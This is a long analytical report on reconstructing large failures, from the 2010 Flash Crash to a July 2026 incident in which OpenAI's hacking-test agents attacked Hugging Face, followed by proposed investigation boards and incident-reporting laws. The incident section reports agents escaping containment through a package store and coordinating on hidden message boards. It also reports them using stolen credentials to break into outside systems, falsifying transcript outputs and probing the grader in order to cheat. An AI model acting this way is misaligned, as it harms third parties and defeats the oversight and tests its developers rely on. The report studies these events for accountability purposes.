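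They then estimated how far such a surplus moves prices, using 34 trading days in 2010 and 2011. Adding 2,400 sell orders at the levels Sarao used lowered the price over the next five seconds by at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is 0.01 per cent). E-minis lost about 500 basis points in the crash, some 37,000 times as much. The effect on price was statistically significant only when they included the day of the crash. They concluded that Sarao's orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the joint report's explanation fitted the data.

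Their paper was a draft, and Grundfest is a former SEC commissioner (Fortune, 2016). But the government's expert, Terrence Hendershott, had found an effect of similar size, and the two sides disagreed mainly about how to interpret it.

The estimate is strong evidence that Sarao was not the main cause, but much weaker evidence that he contributed nothing. It is an average, mostly from calm days with plenty of buyers, and the same order might have a much larger effect when buyers are leaving. Aldrich and his co-authors conceded that nobody could disprove afterwards that other traders' programs had watched the far end of the order book and withdrawn because of what they found there. They also argued that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, he could not have foreseen it. Foreseeability might matter a great deal to a court, but it does not affect whether he was a but-for cause.

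Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, focused on the links between markets rather than on individual traders. Arbitrageurs normally keep the prices of the E-mini and the shares in line, so a large sale in Chicago can reach buyers in other markets. They estimate that these links broke at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, leaving Waddell & Reed selling to buyers in only one market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first drifted apart between exchanges were also the first to crash. On this view, the sale mattered but could have done much less damage if the markets had stayed connected. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

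People also disagree about why prices recovered. CME credited its five-second pause, which gave buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues found that trading in Chicago and New York did not move together normally again until about 2:55. They also found that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been increasingly delayed. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling the reports as late, and the recovery started at once. The labels appeared just after the pause, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The delays could have frightened traders away or been a side effect of the rush of trading.

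### What the logs could not show

Each group of researchers had detailed records, but none had all of them.

| Study | What it could see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Kirilenko and colleagues | Every completed E-mini trade and the accounts behind it | Orders that never traded, including fake ones |
| Aldrich and colleagues | Every order near the market price, to the millisecond | Who placed them |
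| Menkveld and Yueshen | The order book every 25 milliseconds, and Waddell & Reed's own trades | Who else was trading |

The CFTC could have combined much of this information, since it had the legal power to link orders to accounts, and Hendershott worked with Sarao's orders. Even complete logs would not have included the instructions inside the trading programs. A program that stopped buying at 2:44 would have left the same trace whether it was reacting to the falling price, the late reports, a limit on its losses or Sarao's orders.

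The logs also can't show whether the market would have crashed without Waddell & Reed's sale, because that depends on how thousands of other traders would have reacted to prices that never occurred. Nautilus compared modern markets to a nuclear power plant, in which parts interact in unexpected ways and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. In such a system, a small trigger and a large one can produce similar crashes, so the size of a crash is weak evidence of the size of its cause.

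The crash probably would not have happened without the sale, though the sale had this effect only because buyers were already scarce. Sarao was probably a minor contributor at most. It is still unclear how much of the damage came from the high-speed traders and how much from the broken links between markets, because both multiplied the effect of the sale.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Records of share trading were scattered across many exchanges, and in 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build a single database of them, the Consolidated Audit Trail. A database could help explain a crash, but it can't do much to prevent one, except by making manipulators easier to catch. Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025) nevertheless describes it as a system to collect trading data and prevent flash crashes.

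The audit trail covers shares and options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a set price. It does not cover futures, which the CFTC regulates, so it would have missed both Waddell & Reed's sale and Sarao's orders. To reconstruct the same crash today, regulators would still have to combine the audit trail with the futures exchange's records.

The Consolidated Audit Trail took more than a decade to build, and the industry has fought over who pays for it. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan to split the cost, which had reached $250 million a year, and in effect passed it on to brokers and their customers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association sued. On 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the plan as "arbitrary and capricious" but left the database in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding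 Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC's new Republican chairman, Paul Atkins, had already ordered a review. SEC rules from the Biden years had faced concerted opposition from industry and Republican lawmakers, according to a news report carried by the radio station KRRO.

The SEC approved cost cuts that September (InvestmentNews, *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*, 2025). In January 2026 Citadel asked for the return of $119 million in fees, and in February the SEC refused to stop the operators from spending money they had already collected (Law360, *Citadel Securities LLC v. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC*, 2026). In April the SEC asked for public comments on the whole system. In August Atkins announced that the SEC would change the funding, rescind the 2012 rule and consider whether it had the resources to oversee the database itself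 (Roland, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*, 2026). Accounting Today reported that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

The audit trail could therefore end up cheaper and more stable, or much smaller. One saving the exchanges proposed in 2025 was to leave out options market makers' price quotes. Most quotes never become trades, so they are an obvious thing to cut, but Kirilenko and his co-authors could not examine spoofing because they lacked this kind of record. The people deciding what to keep cannot know which records the next inquiry will need. Still, $250 million a year is a real cost, and people can oppose it without wishing to hide evidence.

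### Could regulators reconstruct a crash caused by AI?

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, warned that AI could lead trading firms to take similar positions and react the same way under stress, making a shock worse. It also said a model might learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked good data on it.

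The committee's second warning describes a case like Sarao's, but with a model in place of the human trader. A model rewarded for profit might learn to place orders and later cancel them because doing so moves prices in its favour, even if nobody told it to deceive anyone. Spoofing requires an intention to cancel, so prosecutors would have to decide whose intention counted. If they couldn't charge anyone, there might be no criminal case to change the public account of events, but also no court to demand the model's records.

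Regulators could probably establish the order of events on any one exchange, as they did in 2010, but explaining those events would be harder. Waddell & Reed's program followed a one-sentence rule that explains why it sold faster as trading increased. A model that has learned to trade from data can't be summarized this way. Investigators would need the model itself and the information it received, and no trading database stores either. An order log would also list ten funds that used the same developer's model as ten separate sellers, so regulators could mistake the effect of one model for a coincidence.

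Even if the firms had kept their models, rerunning one with a single condition changed would be valid only for the first few seconds. Investigators could give the model that afternoon's prices, remove one large sale, and record whether it still stopped buying. But its decision would have changed the prices that every other trader saw, so the recorded prices would no longer apply.

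## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: a company's own inquiry and an outside review

Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face could read the attackers' reasoning, because OpenAI had stored much of what its agents wrote as they worked. The Flash Crash investigators could see every trade but not why the trading programs had made it. OpenAI used its agents' records to investigate itself, and so did three outside researchers, who spent six days at its offices on terms they had agreed with the company. Both groups published on 26 August 2026, about six weeks after the attack ended.

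### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. From 7 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It had cut them off from the internet and meant to keep them apart from one another. But some left each other messages in a shared store of software packages and also got onto the internet through it. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems and copied private data and source code.

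In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests how dangerous AI models could be, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

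Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its research systems. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. By the time OpenAI realised what had happened, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

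### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI attributed the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some ExploitGym tasks seem to be impossible, because the weakness the agent has to use cannot lead it to the flag. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the 898 in the test, but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be very persistent, and agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. Messages from other agents then drew agents away from their assigned tasks.

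OpenAI then searched the model's training records and found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Over one training run, agents more often probed systems unrelated to their task. Agents also learned to pass each other information through unofficial channels, and the more serious cases rose sharply. These findings make "rare" a poor description. The combination of causes may have been unusual, but the agents' behaviour that contributed to it had been growing more common for some time.

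OpenAI's other explanation was that the agents ran without the safeguards its customers get. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to measure the most its models could do. After the attack, it built a test of how readily a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that customers use reduced this tendency by a factor of more than 100. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI recommends to customers would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs examined.

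### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI admitted that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response, and there were at least three. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and to the message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked out the package store, and staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it.

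OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the route the agents had used and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way out. The staff on call had known about the message board for a week, but the information had not reached the people who decided whether testing should go on. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

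No court or parliament forced OpenAI to make this serious admission. But the company did not explain why the staff on call let the June test continue or who approved the restart in July. It also wrote that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. At the time, OpenAI was already monitoring its coding agents this way but had paid less attention to research tests. It was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents when it published its report, and official investigations followed.

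### What the outside reviewers agreed to

OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on 29 July that the review would answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
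7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. It is a fair question, and the answer was yes. But it is also the only one that points directly to a cause outside the agents, a test that other people had written. None of the questions was about OpenAI's decisions or its security.

OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It explained that a model first gained administrator control of the package store on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The window left out the unofficial message boards that agents had been using since May. It also left out 19 July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and set off the alert that began the company's investigation. Nearly all the reviewers' data came from 7 July or later.

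The agreement also kept the reviewers from examining whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the reviewers' public report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The reviewers negotiated wording to mark the cuts, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Their private report to OpenAI had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30, and the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI commented on drafts, and the reviewers changed the "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response.

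OpenAI did not pay the outside reviewers, but it gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. They spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not run it either. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, although OpenAI had used their findings in writing it.

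### How more data changed the account

The reviewers had planned on a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the reviewers' account |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | No confident conclusions; the full message board arrived late on the last day |
| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | Kinds of messages and agents' reasoning about ethics clearer; still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was |
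| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | Projects and their authors traced; falsified records discovered |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of a break-in. To test how complete they were, the reviewers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about attacking Hugging Face, and they could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

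For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript it could find from agents that had used the main board during the attack. The reviewers sampled another 100 messages, traced 93 of them to the exact action that produced them, and identified the likely or certain author of six more. They concluded that they had transcripts of a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

The extra transcripts changed the reviewers' account of events as well as their figures. The reviewers had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was a stage in a joint project. It was actually an agent's name, usually one that had assigned work to hundreds of others. With most of the authors identified, the reviewers could follow a single project from the first suggestion to the last experiment. They also learned that agents had succeeded in falsifying their records, which an earlier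 search for deception had missed.

The outside review nearly went ahead with incomplete data. On 3 August the reviewers asked OpenAI for more, but offered to proceed with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer because collecting everything would take much longer. It changed its mind after its own test confirmed how much was missing, which counts in its favour. But the test was possible only because the reviewers had a copy of the whole message board to check the transcripts against. With the transcripts alone, nobody outside OpenAI could have known that most of the evidence was missing.

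### Records that the agents had falsified

The agents tampered with their records because they expected to be graded on them. ExploitGym's creators had described a scorer that checks how an agent obtained its flag. The agents had read this description, and their reasoning shows they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, but OpenAI had not included that check. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and Wijk and colleagues think they could have passed by submitting it. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for a way to make a cheat look legitimate.

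At least 96 transcripts, roughly 7 per cent, contain clear evidence of a false entry. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should return "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had arranged for the computer to run something else. All the cases the reviewers found were small, obvious experiments like this one. The preparations were usually visible too, because an agent had to set up the trick before it could hide anything.

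This is only partly reassuring. The automated search for false entries missed some, including one by the agent that had founded the message board, and skilful falsifications would be harder to find. The reviewers argued that if any agent had managed a large deception, they would also have seen medium-sized ones, and they saw none. They found no agent that had succeeded in rewriting its transcript afterwards, though many had tried. But agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems before the company copied the message board on 20 July, so the reviewers could not rule out changes to the board either.

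OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but the reviewers wrote that agents had altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These statements can both be true if OpenAI meant that no agent had edited a stored log, since the agents had produced false output that was then logged accurately. But anyone who read only OpenAI's report would think the records were reliable.

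The Flash Crash investigators did not face this problem, because traders could not change the exchange's logs. The economists who studied mortgages did, and they caught borrowers' false incomes by comparing them with other records. The reviewers likewise compared transcripts with the message board, but the agents had produced both and OpenAI held both. Hugging Face's own logs are more independent, though they came from systems the agents had broken into. According to The Decoder, these logs record roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

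### An investigator that had taken part

Most transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. OpenAI's filters against hacking interfered at first, and the company had to turn them off for the review.

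The analysis agents made mistakes that took the reviewers some time to notice. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it harmless. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to check, suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

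The reviewers did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have. They expected that they had missed other errors, and they admitted that a capable person with enough time would have done better work. They also had well over a thousand pages of analysis to check. They defended their use of AI by saying that the review would have been completely infeasible without it in the time they had.

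This affects some findings much more than others. When an analysis agent found an attacker discussing how to fool the scorer, a reviewer could read the passage, but there was no passage to check when the agent found almost nothing. The reviewers found only weak signs that agents had tried to deceive people, as opposed to automatic checks, and no agent that had tried to warn anyone. These most important findings about how dangerous the agents were depend on a model's report that there was little to find. OpenAI also saw little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers, but it too relied largely on automated searches.

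Another company's model would have been a better choice for at least part of the work. It could still have made errors, but it would have been less likely to share the attackers' habits of reasoning.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions to their tasks. The reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

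An analysis agent classified 100 agents' reasons for joining the attack at its busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30. The reviewers had no time to check these classifications carefully. They also found that many agents had no clear plan and were just hoping to find something useful.

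The two accounts differ in emphasis, but the difference affects how to respond. Stealing answers is a familiar kind of cheating, and one remedy is to hide the answers better. But a model that studies its examiner in order to deceive it threatens the reliability of any test, including those its developer later runs to check whether the problem is fixed. The reviewers' account is better supported by the evidence, and it is less comfortable for OpenAI.

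### Four explanations and the evidence for each

The agents' conduct is the most obvious explanation. Many recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds, yet over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined the attack. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, and one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. But tens of thousands of agents took the test and only about 1,200 joined the board, so most never faced this choice. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents, so it is impossible to compare how often each of the two models misbehaved. The evidence from training is stronger because it shows similar conduct in other tasks, but it comes from OpenAI alone.

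People chose to leave out the safeguards, and in this case OpenAI did change one condition and measure the result. The hundredfold reduction is large, but the experiments were preliminary and OpenAI did not say which model it had tested. Its conclusion is also good for its business, since it implies that customers are safe from the behaviour. The reviewers thought it likely that the hacking filters would have blocked many of the actions, but that question was outside the scope of their review.

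The impossible tasks clearly made matters worse. Unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the board, but would have made up about 22 per cent if agents had been equally likely to use it whatever their task. According to the reviewers, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. That is more than the share OpenAI found that no model had solved, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag and so counted some cheats as solutions. But agents had responded to impossible tasks in the same way during training in May, when one left a note asking other agents for a missing file it needed. Removing the bad tasks from ExploitGym would have removed one occasion for the behaviour. Neither OpenAI nor the reviewers reported running the test again without them.

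Weak security is the explanation with the best evidence, because agents had already taken over the package store once. OpenAI's repair lasted about two days. The company had relied on a single shared service to give the agents software while keeping them off the internet, and that service contained flaws nobody knew about. Hugging Face also had weaknesses, including unknown flaws in its servers and 14 working user credentials in one of its public datasets.

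Removing any one of the four causes would probably have prevented the attack. Without a route to the internet, the same agents would have cheated inside a sealed system. If they had not been ready to attack an outsider, the hole in the security would have led only to some unauthorised browsing. Turning off the filters was defensible only if the containment was strong, and the warnings in June and July had shown that it was not. OpenAI described a confluence of events, but I would give security more weight in explaining this attack. The agents' conduct may matter more in the next one, since more capable agents will find more of the holes.

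### The case for and against the terms

Critics argued that three people and six days were far too few, and that the dates and questions were too narrow. They particularly objected that the reviewers could not examine how agents took control of OpenAI's own cloud systems. They also pointed out that the reviewers depended on OpenAI, which could cut their text and decline to invite them back if it disliked the result. They said no other industry would call such a review independent, and that OpenAI had gained credit for outside scrutiny while deciding what the outsiders could look at. Some wanted a law forcing companies to accept investigators after any sufficiently serious incident.

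The reviewers conceded part of this in a footnote. METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from letting anyone in. They wrote that these concerns had influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive claims. They also had good reasons to accept the terms. OpenAI let them in during its own investigation, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answered their questions at a very busy time. If they had held out for better terms, the public might have had only OpenAI's account.

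The report gives some evidence of the reviewers' independence. It contradicts OpenAI on the agents' main motive, describes the falsified records more fully and sets out its own weaknesses at length. But readers cannot tell which judgement calls the reviewers made differently to keep the company's goodwill. The men who reviewed the FSA's report on RBS owed their appointment to a parliamentary committee, and one of them told MPs which criticism the regulator had dropped. OpenAI's reviewers could not say where they had changed emphasis and tone, only that they had done so.

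The critics are therefore only partly right to object to the word "independent." The reviewers reached their own conclusions about what the agents did, but they did not investigate OpenAI, so their report is not evidence that the company handled the attack well or badly.

### METR's own proposal

METR set out what a proper investigation would require on 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary of the proposal, investigators should first establish the scope and character of the misbehaviour, then look for its root cause, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced it and whether the developer's remedies would work. The first six questions in the OpenAI review closely resemble ones in the proposal, but the review does not include the questions about root causes.

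| METR's proposal | The OpenAI review |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol but not to the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90 per cent of activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Automated searches of training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
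| For the most thorough inquiries, experiments that leave out parts of the training data | Outside the scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The review fits the description of the narrower kind, and it did establish basic facts. It is a reasonable start, provided that someone carries out the rest of the investigation.

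The largest obstacle to outside testing is that OpenAI has locked away the main model. It had good reason to, since the model had just broken into another company, and encrypting a model is much better than deleting it. But outsiders cannot test whether the model would attack again if its tasks were possible, its safeguards were on or the other agents were silent. OpenAI did search its training records and concluded that it had rewarded the agents for similar conduct before the attack. That may well be the most important finding in either report, but the reviewers had agreed not to examine it.

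## Who could investigate a large AI failure at the end of 2026

OpenAI could set the terms of the METR and Redwood review because no public body had the power to conduct it instead. The United States had come closest to having such a body with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major computer break-ins from 2022 until the government dismissed all its members in January 2025.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

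President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), in May 2021, a few months after Russian hackers were found to have used a software supplier, SolarWinds, to get into several federal agencies. According to MeriTalk's *Rep Garbarino Wants More Transparent Cyber Safety Review Board*, it had up to 20 members. The director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, appointed them all, and CISA managed and paid for the board. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the board's charter required members from agencies such as the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI. The director added others from private companies, including the co-chair, Heather Adkins, who ran security engineering at Google.

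The Cyber Safety Review Board could not subpoena anyone. Tarah Wheeler, a security specialist who had investigated break-ins, told CyberScoop that a company's lawyers had once told her to "shut up". In testimony in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Safety Review Board*, she said that if the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, worked the same way, its investigators would include the chief pilot of Boeing and an executive from Delta.

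The board's third review tested both weaknesses the most. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. Adkins recused herself because Google competes with Microsoft. In its April 2024 report, the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's corporate culture had given security too low a priority.

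The board also made Microsoft correct its public account. In September 2023 the company had published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. It told the board in November that this explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. So a board without subpoena power can get a powerful company to cooperate and still criticise it harshly. But Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the government and had much to lose by refusing. The board also did not find out how the hackers stole the key. Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have shown it, and a subpoena could not have recovered them.

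Outsiders could not check the board's reasoning the way they could check the FCIC's. Herr (2024) testified to the Senate that the board's published reports contained only public information unless the organisations concerned had agreed to include more. This restriction probably helped persuade companies to talk.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump's first day back in office, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group that had broken into American telephone companies. Four Democratic senators asked DHS to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman, wanted a review of its structure first, because he thought it lacked the independence,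 transparency and authority of the NTSB.

Garbarino's criticism was much the same as Wheeler's, and the dismissals supported it. Officials could end an inquiry into a major hack by removing the people running it, because no law protected those people. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have made the board permanent by statute, but Congress never passed it.

### The bills for a new board

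On 18 November 2026 Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House of Representatives, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, a majority of the board would have to approve each investigation, and the board could not regulate, punish or assign civil or criminal liability. The bill also has rules on membership, conflicts of interest and access to information. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the board would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases, which would include attacks linked to AI. Neither article mentions a subpoena power.

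Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, had proposed a stronger board in September. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the president would appoint its five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and that no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses, would have its own engineers and forensic experts, and would also investigate near misses. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds that the board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings.

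| | Cyber Safety Review Board | ROOT CAUSE Act | Markey's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | DHS | CISA | Independent, coordinating with the commerce secretary |
| Members | Up to 20, all chosen by CISA's director | Set by rules in the bill | Five, with at most three from one party |
| Subpoenas | No | None mentioned in press accounts | Yes |
| Sponsors | Created by presidential order | One Republican, one Democrat | One Democrat |
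| Position in early December 2026 | No members since January 2025 | Before the House | Before the Senate |

Markey's board would be much harder to dismiss and could demand the transcripts and models that an inquiry would need. The ROOT CAUSE Act is more likely to win Republican support, but it would put the board back inside CISA, where officials ended the last one. CISA is also short of staff. It had about 1,000 fewer people than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*. In that article, Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, blames the administration for weakening the agency.

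Both bills are about cyberattacks, so it is doubtful that either board could investigate a crash caused by investment funds' AI agents all selling at once. The SEC and CFTC would have to investigate it, as they did after the Flash Crash, but they regulate markets, not AI developers.

Senators blocked another bill, for an AI Safety Board, in September. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, had proposed a different kind of board in July. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board to write tests and best practices, with no power to investigate failures. Experts from AI companies could be members but would have to disclose their financial ties publicly and stay out of decisions that would directly benefit them or their employers. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including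 its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), at least 21 days before release. That might help later investigators, who would know that a government agency had examined the original model. But the rule would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had never meant to release it.

None of these bills had passed by early December, and all will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless someone reintroduces them. The strongest state-level option was only a proposal from the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, for Utah's AI office to investigate incidents as aviation investigators do (StateScoop, *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*). The proposal would cover only companies that had joined the state's scheme for testing new products under relaxed rules.

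### What developers must report

An inquiry cannot start until someone knows a failure has happened. California, New York and the European Union have laws that require large AI developers to report serious incidents.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
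| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

SB 53 covers only a few kinds of incident, including a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, but agents did deceive OpenAI's checks, and the test was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception. OpenAI might therefore have had to report it, though a lawyer could argue either way. The state keeps the reports confidential and publishes anonymised summaries.

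Neither state law expressly requires a developer to keep the model and transcripts involved in an incident, or gives officials a right to inspect them. In California, a developer that redacts its published safety documents must keep the full version for five years. The full version would help an investigator find out what the company had promised, but not what the agents did.

European officials have more power. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Companies that sign also commit to keeping their incident records for at least five years. OpenAI has signed. Since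 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, ask for source code and fine companies that refuse.

After a failure, the Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, to tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes. However, the EU has postponed the Act's main duties for such systems until December 2027 at the earliest, and the rule does not apply to general-purpose models as such. It is also unclear how far the Act covers a research model that its developer never puts on the European market. The Act more clearly covers GPT-5.6 Sol, but few of the attackers ran on it.

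Members of both American parties want a national incident-reporting law. A bill by Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give developers seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade oversight, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed something similar in October. Under her proposal, MeriTalk reports, developers would also have to give qualified auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents. Moran's bill does not appear to require this.

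Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Moran and a Democrat, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let DHS order a developer to shut a system down and require reports within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report it.

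### The inquiries opened in 2026

By December several official bodies were investigating OpenAI or its competitors, but each had its own purpose, and no one was responsible for explaining an AI failure from start to finish.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. It can demand documents and testimony, and courts will enforce its demands, so it has more power over the companies than METR and Redwood had. But it investigates in private, and it is looking for unfair or deceptive business practices. If it found that a company had made misleading promises about safety, it could settle the case without explaining why the agents behaved as they did.

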